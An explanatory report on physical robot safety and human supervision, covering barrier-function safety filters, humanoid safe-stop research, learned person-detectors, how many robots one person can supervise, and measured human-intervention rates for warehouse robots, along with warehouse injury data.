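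Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, built such a filter from the separation rule. Their barrier function, h, is the smallest distance there would be between the person and the robot if the robot braked now, minus a 25-centimetre minimum. In 15,000 simulated seconds with recorded human movements, an arm with a standard speed limiter completed 41 laps of its task. An arm with the new filter completed 789 because it slowed down and moved slightly aside instead of halting. A version that could swerve freely completed 994 laps, but it reached only 63% of its target points and sometimes swung into the operator's space.

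The lap counts are from simulation, and the tests on a real UR10e arm were less reassuring. The arm followed its path well, with a mean error of 1.1 centimetres, but h sometimes fell below zero while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person had approached too fast for the arm to reverse. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger minimum distance, which would lose some of the speed gained. The software also failed to find a command in time in 0.0004% of its cycles and reused the previous one. At 500 cycles a second, that is about seven times an hour. Each lapse lasts only two thousandths of a second and is probably harmless, but the comparison with level d, at one dangerous failure in a million hours, shows that a mathematical guarantee is far from a safety rating. The guarantee also assumes that the camera has located the person correctly.

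### When stopping is dangerous

These protections all assume that a stopped robot is safe. A fixed arm or a four-wheeled cart stays where it is without power, but a walking humanoid falls over. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". In a Siemens reference design for ordinary machines, two switches that cut the power fail dangerously about 1.5 times in a billion hours, well within level e. A humanoid can't use them that way because it needs power and working balance software to stand still.

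Ding and colleagues surrounded a small humanoid, a Unitree G1, with certified equipment to find out where certification fails: a light curtain, an emergency stop and a safety controller with a wireless link. Engineers can assess everything until the stop command leaves the controller. The command then goes to an ordinary computer and the maker's balance policy, for which nobody has a failure rate, so the complete system has no performance level.

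In 12 trials, the team cut the link while the robot was moving, and each time it came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but 12 successes are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 22%. The stop is also slow enough that a person could walk almost 1.8 metres during the worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds, which is more than the shorter side of the 3 by 1.5 metre cell. Braking harder may not help, because a robot with one foot in the air has to finish its step and can fall if it stops too abruptly.

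Some researchers now use runtime assurance to train robots to predict whether they can still stop without falling. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) replay states from a real robot's logs in simulation, trigger the stop from each one and record whether the robot falls. A network trained on the results estimates the chance of a successful stop and triggers the stop before that chance gets too low.

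Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, train the stopping movement as well. It succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 simulated starting positions, and most failures came at speeds above 2 to 3 metres a second. Two networks predict whether a stop will work, and unless both predict that it will, the robot softens its joints and goes down. In one simulated test, the pair approved 31 of 797 stops that ended in a fall and rejected about one in ten that would have worked.

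Long and colleagues tried five motions 30 times each on a real G1. The robot fell one to three times on each of the three easiest motions and 28 times on the hardest. The second-hardest failed about half the time according to their comparison with simulation, but their list of counts shows only one fall. All these figures are less certain because they inferred the falls from the networks' own output and did not record the robot's posture. Even at one fall in 30, a site that needed one stop a day would see a fall about once a month. That may be acceptable when nobody is nearby, but it is poor protection for a person whose approach triggered the stop.

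There is no finished standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. ISO's catalogue entry *Robotics* lists a draft for them, ISO 25785-1. Work on it began in May 2025, and according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), more than 120 experts from 17 countries aim to publish it around May 2028. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a robot dog patrolling an open car park.

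### Dropped loads and hidden people

A robot can also stop correctly and still hurt somebody with what it is carrying. If a protective stop cuts power to a suction gripper, the carton may fall. A carton dropped from a height of 1.5 metres by an arm moving at 2 metres a second lands about 1.1 metres ahead, and the separation formula does not account for that distance. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2011 standard already covered how grippers hold a load when energy fails, and that the new edition adds more detailed requirements. Spring-closed grippers solve much of the problem, but they do not help if the policy gripped the carton badly. Ding and colleagues also warn that a stop halfway through handling may leave the workpiece in an unknown state.

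In crops, it is hard to detect a person at all. A laser scanner registers both leaves and legs as obstacles. If the robot reacts to every leaf, it hardly moves, but if engineers program it to ignore foliage, it may ignore somebody crouching between the vines. A field robot can make up for this by driving slowly. Suppose the robot from the worked example can't detect a person until they step out of the row 0.8 metres ahead. To stop in time, it has to stay below about 0.5 metres a second, half its normal speed. Only a bumper or a better sensor will protect somebody lying in its path under the leaves, however slowly it drives.

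### Can a learned person-detector be a safety function?

A camera with a trained network might recognize a boot or a hat among leaves where a scanner detects only foliage. In factories, learned detectors can let robots work faster. Bricher and Müller used them to tell people from objects, and even heads from hands, so that a robot arm slowed only as much as the nearest body part required. This shortened the work cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They describe the work as a feasibility study with few participants and state that the system is not a certified safety system.

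International guidance doesn't rule out letting learned software make safety decisions. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) summarizes how ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI components by usage level and technology class. Usage levels run from A1, where the AI makes decisions inside the safety system, to D, where it can't affect the safety function. Technology classes run from I, for AI that engineers can develop and check with existing methods, to III, for AI that they can't. A learned detector that alone decides when to stop a robot would be at level A1 and probably in class II or III. For such cases, the technical report recommends separate acceptance criteria for the data, the training and the output. Nemko, a testing company, says the report contains no mandatory requirements and is a foundation for a planned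 specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

Nobody can easily prove how often a learned detector fails. A draft of ISO/IEC's report *Artificial intelligence* (2023) warns that the performance of learned functions is hard to guarantee and that training data may leave out rare but critical conditions. Conventional calculations of failure rates start from parts that break, but a network can miss a person even when every part is working.

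Engineers would need about 3 million hours of testing without a dangerous miss to show with 95% confidence that a detector meets the limit for level d. A thousand robots could collect that in four months if somebody noticed every miss and conditions stayed the same. Updating the detector would restart the count, which is a good reason to freeze it even if the rest of the robot keeps learning. Current models are far from meeting this limit. Google DeepMind's ER 2 made seven errors per hundred when detecting nearby people. If only one of those seven errors were a missed person, and the robot met one person an hour, it would miss somebody about every hundred hours.

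Certified sensors are improving in the meantime. Parma and colleagues note that suppliers have begun to offer certified tracking of people since a 2022 specification for vision-based protective devices. Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announces a fast, fenceless arm whose safety functions, including built-in detection of nearby objects, all meet level d. The company advertises "Physical AI", but in the announcement it describes detecting objects by their distance and does not claim that a learned network makes the safety decision.

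For now, the most defensible way to use a learned detector is to let it slow or stop the robot sooner but never overrule the scanner. If the detector misses someone, the scanner still works as before, and a false alarm only causes a delay. However, this arrangement gives up the 15% saving, because Bricher and Müller's arm gains time by moving faster when the network finds no person close by, which is when a miss is dangerous. This arrangement is harder to maintain in a vineyard. The detector starts as an extra safeguard, but once the grower lets the robot drive faster because the camera usually spots people, their safety depends on the camera.

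## How many robots can one person supervise?

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can handle at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, work it out from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably well without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then takes to get it working well again. The formula is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

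A robot that works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help has a fan-out of 20/1 + 1 = 21. The supervisor helps each robot in turn while the other 20 work, and gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

In practice robots also wait for attention, because the supervisor is busy or hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add that wait to the formula:

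fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

With an average wait of 1 minute, the same robot has a fan-out of only 20/2 + 1 = 11. This calculation is cautious because a robot waiting in a queue does no work but doesn't keep the supervisor busy either. Even so, Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast.

Neglect time can be misleading because, as Olsen and Goodrich point out, a designer can lengthen it just by slowing the robot down. It also depends on how nervous the supervisor is. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long a person thinks it can. If a nervous supervisor spends a minute checking the robot that can work alone for 20 minutes after every 5 minutes of work, its fan-out drops from 21 to 6. In their study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated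 how many robots people managed.

Inexperience probably makes this worse. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and step in when they thought it was in trouble. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. However, only five of the 27 were experienced.

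False alarms also take up the supervisor's time. If an arm raises 21 alarms an hour, nearly all of them false, and each takes a minute to check, one person can supervise fewer than three such arms.

### When several robots call at once

The figure of 21 assumes that the robots take turns. If they call at random, some calls overlap while at other times the supervisor has nothing to do. Standard queueing formulas give the following results for robots that work alone for 20 minutes on average and need 1 minute of help on average, with both times varying randomly:

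| Robots | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for help | Robots working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 51% | 46 seconds | 10.1 |
| 15 | 67% | 1.4 minutes | 13.4 |
| 21 | 87% | 3.2 minutes | 17.4 |

Going from 15 robots to 21 adds only four working robots and more than doubles the wait. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance dropped significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that rule, one person should supervise about 15 of these robots.

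The table still assumes that each robot needs help independently of the others. If a delivery of glossy bags stops ten arms in the same minute, the tenth arm waits nine minutes, even if the supervisor had been idle all morning.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help one robot needed while it learned four tasks. The most demanding task, which involved a test tube, required 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work. At that rate, ten robots would take up 31% of one person's time, compared with 8.5% for ten robots on the easiest task. Based on these averages, one person might be able to supervise ten robots, but the paper did not test ten together, and it warns that the averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. It suggests staggering the robots' work and pausing only the one that needs help.

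The order in which a supervisor responds to robots also matters. In simulations of robots surveying an area, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the robots covered ground much faster under a better scheduling rule than under first come, first served. It also found that the largest useful team is never smaller than the fan-out, which seems to contradict Perkins and colleagues. The two studies may be measuring different things. An extra robot can add to the total work even if it often waits, whereas Perkins and colleagues looked at how many robots real people kept going.

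### What happens as researchers add robots

In the classic experiments, the limit was around eight robots. In *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008), people controlled four, eight or twelve robots in a simulated search for disaster victims. Performance rose from four robots to eight and fell at twelve, while workload rose at every step. *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) found the same pattern.

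Those numbers are out of date, because robots then needed much more direction. Waymo now has about 43 robotaxis for each remote agent on duty. The pattern is more likely to hold today, because people still have to divide their attention.

Sharing one person among several robots can be worthwhile even if each robot does slightly worse, provided that failures cause no damage and the robots can try again. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided robots that pushed objects in cluttered scenes. The success rate was 70% when the person guided one robot at a time and 60% with four in parallel. If every run had used its full five minutes, guiding four in parallel would have produced more than three times as many successes per hour of the person's time than guiding one robot at a time.

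More recent experiments suggest that the interface matters as much as the number of robots. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, asked 23 people to guide simulated cars through road works. Between one and four cars sent help requests at once, and participants had two minutes to handle them all. On a 20-point scale, average workload rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four. Participants also missed more requests, especially when they had to draw each car's path with the mouse. They coped much better when they could pick from up to three paths suggested by the car.

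In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) tested whether warnings help people supervise several robots. Their 21 participants watched three or six simulated robots on a map, and every five seconds one robot began to drift off its route. If nobody intervened, it either corrected itself after six seconds or stopped completely. With six robots and no warnings, the median participant let two robots stop in a 2.5-minute session. When an icon showed which robot was drifting, the median was zero, and people reacted about two seconds sooner. With the icons, participants let no more robots stop when watching six than when watching three. However, the total number of problems was the same with three robots as with six, so the experiment tested whether people could watch more robots, not whether they could solve more problems.

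### Fading attention and being out of the loop

Reliable robots create two difficulties for the people who supervise them. The first is maintaining vigilance, because attention fades when little happens. Evidence for this goes back to experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948, in which people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four during the second.

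The second is the out-of-the-loop problem. Someone who hasn't been following the work needs time to understand the situation before they can help. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured this delay for cars in a 2017 simulator study. The 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over from an automated car when prompted in situations that were not urgent. Those drivers were already in the driver's seat, but a remote supervisor may first have to work out which robot needs help and where it is.

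Cummings and Mitchell found both problems in the same task, in which 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. Failure to notice that a drone needed attention accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones, far more than queues did. Including waiting time reduced the number of drones they predicted one person could handle by 36 to 67%. The reduction was smallest with software that acted by itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Software that flagged busy periods ahead and suggested changes did worst, because people became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is weak, but the result should concern dashboard designers.

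Direct evidence from robots is more limited. In *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, Lewis, Lee and Chien (2011) had pairs of people control 24 simulated search robots. Automatic path planning improved the results but appeared to weaken people's awareness of the situation. The experiments by Colley and Bahodi lasted only minutes at a time and kept participants busy, so they provide little evidence of how well people supervise robots in the fifth hour of a quiet night shift. To judge that, a site has to rely on the older laboratory work and its own records.

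### Remote driving and remote assistance

How many robots one person can help remotely depends heavily on the kind of help. Remote driving (teleoperating a vehicle) takes the driver's whole attention, whereas a person giving remote assistance can turn to another machine soon after answering a request.

California's vehicle rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January text of the rules, defines a remote driver as someone who does part or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. A remote assistant gives advice when the vehicle can't manage a situation. The assistant may set a new goal or tell the vehicle to reach a stable, stopped condition, but does not drive. The state adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, and FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* confirms that they keep this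 distinction. The rules cover road vehicles, but the distinction is also useful for a warehouse cart.

Delay is a much bigger problem for remote driving. Suppose the camera picture takes 0.3 seconds to reach the driver and the driver's command takes 0.2 seconds to get back. A cart moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 75 centimetres in that time, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts. The driver also sees the effect of each correction late and may steer too far. Colley and colleagues cite earlier research concluding that remote takeovers within seconds are unsafe at high speed. That limits such takeovers to vehicles that are moving at less than 10 miles an hour or have already stopped.

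A half-second delay hardly matters to an assistant who spends ten seconds choosing a route. But the answer can go out of date. If a forklift parks in the chosen aisle while the assistant is thinking, the robot must detect it before setting off. Colley and colleagues left delay out of their simulation, so the advantage of assistance here is inferred rather than measured.

If the connection drops, a remotely driven robot loses its driver in the middle of a movement and has to rely on its onboard fallback. A robot waiting for advice can keep waiting, and the others can work until they need help. When the connection returns, all the stranded robots request help at the same time, which is a problem for the supervisor.

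Some communication delays are too long for a human to help the robot at all. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space-robotics professionals. One described a mission with a communication delay of an hour or more and operations that last a few minutes, so the robot has to do everything itself.

### What a good request for help contains

A robot's request for help is well timed if it comes when a person can help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested different approaches to requesting help with 20 people and a real Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, as it explored an outdoor site. Each participant completed three ten-minute sessions while also checking how the robot had labelled the objects it found. In one session, the robot sent no alerts. In another, it followed fixed rules, such as asking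 for help when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. In the remaining session, a learned system asked for help when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to make a difference.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | Not applicable | 47% | 63% |
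| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned system interrupted people less, and more of its interruptions were worthwhile. Most participants were novices and each supervised only one robot, so the result may not apply to a control room with twenty robots.

The content of the request should save the supervisor from having to investigate. It needs:

- a current image that shows the surroundings as well as the problem
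- the reason for the call and what the robot has already tried
- a few possible actions, with a way to reject them all
- how much time is left, and what the robot will do if nobody answers

The support for these items is uneven. The best evidence is for offering actions, because participants in the road-works experiment did best when they could choose a path. Some evidence also supports including the image. Colley and colleagues describe a project in which 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and complained that they couldn't see all around the vehicle. Participants in Colley and colleagues' own study asked for a display that switches to the most urgent case, which requires each robot to report how long it can wait. The argument for listing failed attempts is simply that it stops a supervisor from suggesting a grasp that has already failed.

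A hurried supervisor who is given suggested actions may accept a bad one. The option to reject them all helps only if the supervisor has time to think.

A robot's request for help must also reach the right person. A remote operator can choose a different route for a cart, but someone on site has to remove plastic wrap caught in its wheel. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) paired 20 participants as remote and local operators of a nursing robot. Sending each failure to the operator better suited to it significantly shortened the time to finish the task.

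### Does a person on call make a robot safe?

A human supervisor can't respond to an alert quickly enough to prevent fast dangers. In the Spot experiment, the robot took an average of 14 seconds to get going again after a fixed-rule alert and 11 seconds after a learned one, even though participants were already sitting at the screen. The difference was not statistically significant. In 11 seconds, a cart moving at 1.5 metres a second would travel more than 16 metres.

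A person on call can prevent harm that develops over minutes, for example by moving a robot that has stopped in front of a fire exit. This works only if the robot recognises the problem and its message gets through. The time taken to answer is also only part of the delay. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, but a blocked vehicle may take longer to move.

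Human intervention can also add risk. One professional interviewed by Smith and colleagues said their company let people abort an operation to increase trust in the system, although aborting at the wrong moment could make things more dangerous.

A site that relies on an on-call supervisor should time the whole response, from the start of the problem until the robot is safe, and look at the slowest cases as well as the average. With 15 of the 20-minute robots, a problem waits an average of 83 seconds before anyone looks at it. If a problem becomes dangerous within a minute, the robot has to make itself safe before it asks for help.

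## Where do warehouse robots still need people?

Warehouse robots need the most human help when they handle single items and the least when they carry packed goods. The best public evidence comes from Amazon, which has more than a million robots and has published failure rates for two of the harder tasks. Makers of humanoid robots have disclosed much less. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, rates individual warehouse robots at a "primitive" level, roughly one skill at a time, based on company reports.

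### Moving goods

The type of robot Amazon has used longest follows markers on the floor to carry whole shelf units from a storage field to workstations around the field's edge. People normally stay out of the field, so the robots rarely encounter anything unexpected. But items sometimes fall off the shelves, and a person has to walk in to fetch them. In 2019 Amazon described a vest for these workers that makes nearby robots slow down and steer around the wearer.

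Large fleets can coordinate their own traffic. In *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (2026), 100 mobile robots completed about 30,000 transport tasks in a working warehouse over several days. Central software revised their routes every ten seconds and resolved conflicts where aisles crossed or robots blocked each other.

People often still load and unload warehouse robots. ITPro reports that DHL passed 500 million picks in 2024 with mobile robots from Locus Robotics, but in that system the robot drives to the shelf and a person picks the items. Paul Miller of Forrester describes a robot that one worker loads in the warehouse and another unloads at an assembly station. He doesn't consider it truly autonomous, but he thinks it does useful work and doubts that most sites would gain much from more autonomy.

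Amazon's Proteus has more freedom because it finds its own way around obstacles. According to FashionUnited's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robots*, the current version moves carts weighing nearly 400 kg in the dock areas of 25 US fulfilment centres. The version presented in 2026 takes instructions in everyday language and can work throughout a building. Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* reports that Amazon is still testing it in its labs and plans to use it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Workers will no longer need special software to direct the robot, but they may have to notice when it misunderstands them. The new version will also work around more people than the current one does at the docks, and it has no operating record yet to show how often it will need help.

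Software is also taking over some of the monitoring. *Eluna* (2026) describes a program based on a language model that monitors robotic conveyors in a live warehouse, where one faulty station can slow the whole building within minutes. Operators used to read the dashboards, look up the procedure and arrange the repair themselves. The program has responded to about 8,000 triggers and produced 3,435 alerts and 1,078 maintenance tickets, but technicians still have to do the repairs.

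### Picking packages from a pile

Amazon's Robin robots lift packages from a jumbled pile on a conveyor and put them on mobile robots. In 2023, the fleet was handling up to 6 million packages a day (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023, *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation*). To choose a grip, Robin uses rules written by engineers to propose options and a learned model to rank them by their chance of success.

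Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, added a second model that shifts and rotates a proposed grip before the arm moves. They compared a million picks with this model and a million without it, in test cells built to resemble Robin's. Missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%. (The published confidence intervals are narrower than a million picks can justify, but the difference is far too large to be chance.)

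How often an arm needs human help depends mostly on where missed packages land. The arm can retry a package that stays on the conveyor, but a person has to clear one that lands outside, because it may block the cell. At the improved rate, an arm that makes 1,000 picks an hour would miss 18 of them. If one miss in ten landed outside the conveyor, a person would have to visit the arm about twice an hour.

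The new model didn't help with a more common problem. In about 4.5% of cases, the software found no usable grip because the arm couldn't reach the package or would have hit something. The arm also picked up two or more packages at once in slightly under 1% of cases. This became a little more frequent with the new model, perhaps because its grips were better.

### Putting items on shelves

Stowing is harder than picking packages because the robot has to push an item into a crowded fabric bin with elastic bands across its front. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon system that has done this more than 500,000 times in a large warehouse. The system appears to be the stowing half of Vulcan, Amazon's touch-sensing robot. Learned models estimate the free space in each bin, while engineers designed the pushing and inserting movements.

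Human observers checked the results of 100,000 attempts. The hourly figures below combine their results with the system's average of 224 items stowed per hour in March 2025:

| Outcome | Share of attempts | Per robot per hour | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.86% | 224 | Nothing |
| Item not inserted, but still in the gripper | 9.31% | 24 | The robot returns it to a buffer for another attempt |
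| Something falls to the floor | 3.77% | 10 | A person picks it up |
| Other fault, such as an item sticking out | 0.82% | 2 | A person puts it right |
| Damage | 0.24% | 0.6 | A person deals with the damaged item |

The robot succeeds in 86% of attempts and recovers from about two thirds of its failures without help. The remaining failures, 4.83% of attempts, require a person's help about every five minutes, which puts the robot at about Level 1 on the Illinois scale. That rating may be too low, because a worker can collect several fallen items in one round, as long as they aren't in the way.

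Some of these drops happen because the robot continues with risky stows. In 4.8% of stows the bands don't open fully, and an item can catch on them and shoot back out of the bin. The system goes ahead even when it detects this, because 60% of such attempts still succeed and trying takes only a few seconds. That makes sense if speed is the main concern and someone is nearby to pick things up. Hudson and colleagues say this behaviour has to change as the system grows, and they are developing a model that decides when to abort.

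Damage is rarer but harder to detect. Item tracking can register a drop automatically, but a stow that bends a book's pages looks much like a successful one unless somebody checks. Books accounted for much of the damage because their pages can catch on a neighbouring item and fold back.

People also prepare items before they reach the robot. One worker supplies three robots, taking items out of their containers, checking them for damage, and rejecting those the robots can't handle, such as liquids. The published success rate therefore applies only to items that a person has already judged suitable. The system's design target is to stow 80% of the items in the warehouse, so people would still handle the other 20% even if it met that target.

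Human stowers on the same floor averaged 243 items an hour, only 8% more than the robots. Hudson and colleagues don't compare defect rates, so it's unclear whether the robots drop more items than people do. They suggest giving the robots the top shelves, where people need stepladders, and estimate that this would make the human stowers 4.5% faster. Amazon has taken a similar approach with Vulcan, which works on the top and bottom rows, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*. When Vulcan can't pick an item, it signals a human worker to take over.

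### Stacking, unloading and packing trays

There is much less public evidence on how often people have to help robots stack packages, stack totes (open plastic containers) or unload trailers than there is for picking and stowing. FreightWaves describes two Amazon robots that stack, Cardinal and STARK. Cardinal lifts packages of up to 50 pounds from a pile, reads their labels and fits them tightly into carts. STARK moves full totes from conveyors onto carts, and Amazon plans to expand it from a pilot in Barcelona to 15 European sites by 2027. Totes are much easier to handle than packages because they are all rigid and similar in shape. Boston Dynamics sells a mobile arm called Stretch for unloading boxes from trailers, where the load may have shifted on the road.

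The Mercedes-Benz trial with 96% success involved kitting, a related warehouse task. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) explains that Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids arranged loose parts in trays in the exact order each car on the line required. They did this on active production lines in Hungary and Germany. Világgazdaság's *Már a kecskeméti Mercedes-gyárban is munkába álltak az ember alakú robotok* (2026) describes the tests as experimental for now.

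How much human correction the robot needs depends on whether the 96% success rate refers to single parts or whole trays. If it refers to parts and a tray holds ten, about a third of the trays would contain at least one failure (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34), and someone would have to check every tray unless the robot could detect which ones were wrong. If it refers to whole trays, only one in 25 would need correction.

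The robots also had extra training for this job. Apptronik's chief executive said the models improved notably within a few weeks of that training. Without such preparation, results can be far lower. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the July model, tested on general picking up with an Apollo robot and an earlier hand, succeeded 76.3% of the time from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. The two sets of figures come from different models, hands and tasks, so they don't measure the effect of training, but they suggest that a warehouse shouldn't expect 96% on the first day of a new job.

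A low intervention rate can still leave plenty of human work. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports on a robot that soldered motor cables in a factory for 5 hours and 10 minutes. Unplanned interventions added about 0.5%, or a minute and a half, to the production time. But an operator came by regularly to load and unload materials and inspect the finished motors. A warehouse that counts only unplanned interventions would miss nearly all of this labour.

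### Remote crews

People can handle some exceptions from outside the building. Plus One Robotics, a Texas company, sells vision software for picking arms along with a remote assistance service. When the software can't determine where to grip, it sends an image to a staff member called a crew chief, who marks the item or chooses a grip. These answers can also help train the software, as with Ultra's packing robots.

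Plus One has advertised that one crew chief can look after as many as 50 robots. That figure comes from the company's marketing, not an independent test. If each call for help takes ten seconds to answer and the crew chief is busy no more than 70% of the time, one person can answer about 250 calls an hour, or five per robot. An arm that makes 1,000 picks an hour could therefore need help at most about once every 200 picks.

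Amazon's test cells would have needed far more help than that. If the software had placed a call whenever it found no usable grip, one crew chief could have served only five or six arms. Some of those calls would also have been pointless, because a remote worker can suggest a better grip but can't help when the item is beyond the arm's reach.

A warehouse with an excellent remote crew still needs someone nearby to pick up dropped packages, clear jammed conveyors and replace torn suction cups. That person can cover a larger area if the crew handles the problems that require only judgement. Remote help is most valuable for robot arms that often pause for a decision but rarely drop anything.

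### Humanoids that carry totes

Agility Robotics' Digit, a two-legged robot that carries totes, has the longest commercial record of any humanoid in a warehouse. Agility Robotics (2026) reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at a Georgia site run by the logistics company GXO, under an agreement that began in June 2024. That is an average of roughly 120 or more totes a day through late October 2026. GXO plans to use Digit at two more sites from early 2027.

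Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* reports that Agility puts the robot's accuracy on those totes at about 98%. That would mean around 2,000 totes didn't go as planned, though the robot may have corrected some of them without human help. Agility has not said how many robots will work at the new sites or what productivity gain it expects. KultureGeek's *Digit* sensibly suggests judging the expansion by uptime, human interventions, incidents avoided and cost per tote moved.

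The humanoid robot Digit still needs human supervision at a South Carolina factory owned by the parts maker Schaeffler. *Factory Paying Human Worker to Watch Robot Worker All Day* (Wilkins), which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal in March 2026, says that Digit works there eight hours a day while a contractor for Agility watches it. The robot works inside a plexiglass enclosure because it can't detect people. *Fabrika u SAD-u zaposlila robota, a potom i čovjeka da ga čuva* (Forbes BiH) adds that the worker who used to do Digit's job moved to quality control.

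Constant supervision removes most of the economic benefit. Agility puts the cost of the robot at $10 to $25 an hour, and entry-level jobs at the plant start at $20. If the person watching the robot also costs $20 an hour, the two together cost $30 to $45. If one person could watch ten robots, supervision would add only $2 an hour per robot. However cheap humanoids become, they will save money at such a plant only if they can work with much less supervision.

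Agility designed its next model to work without the enclosure. Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* describes AI-based detection of people and an independent safety controller that makes the robot avoid them, stop or sit down. A seated robot can't topple onto anyone. The company aims for general availability in late 2027. The robot's ability to work safely beside people remains a design goal until customers use it on busy floors.

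### Do robots make warehouses safer?

Robots can take over heavy lifting and work on ladders, but they can also speed up the work left for people. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied both effects using data from more than 140 Amazon warehouses. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that robotic fulfilment centres had 40% fewer severe injuries than conventional ones but 77% more non-severe injuries, with the sharpest increase during busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers and found markedly different opinions at the two kinds of site. Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds* attributes the increase in minor injuries to higher productivity demands and repetitive tasks.

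Older figures show more serious injuries at robotic sites. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, analysed the injury records that employers submit to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites its finding that Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, over 54% more than its other sites. This may not contradict the academic study, because the Center counts an injury as serious even if it only moves the worker to lighter duties, and the study may have classed many such injuries as non-severe. If a conventional site had equal numbers of severe and non-severe injuries, a 40% fall in severe injuries and a 77% rise in non-severe ones would increase the total by about 18%.

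The Center found that Amazon employed 39% of US warehouse workers in 2024 but accounted for 56% of serious injuries, Engadget reports. Other employers had 61% of the workers and 44% of the injuries, so Amazon's serious injury rate was about twice theirs. Because many of those employers also use robots, the comparison can't show how much robots contribute to injuries.

Amazon maintains that its robots improve safety and reduce repetitive work. A spokesperson responding to a different report told Fortune (2023) that the company's injury rates had improved significantly and were slightly above average in some areas and slightly below in others. That is hard to reconcile with the Center's 2024 figures, which put Amazon's serious injury rate 44% above even an average that includes its own workers. But the company may have been referring to other years, types of injury or comparison groups.

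None of these comparisons can separate harm caused by robots from harm caused by faster work, because warehouses usually introduced the two together. Carrier Management (2020) summarises an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, which found that Amazon expected workers to handle about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones. A shoulder strain caused by the higher pace counts as an injury at a robotic site even if no robot came near the worker. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon’s ‘Safe’ New Robot Won’t Fix Its Worker Injury Problem* also attributes injuries to higher quotas. Robotic sites may also differ from traditional ones in age, size and the goods they handle, which makes a simple comparison even less reliable.

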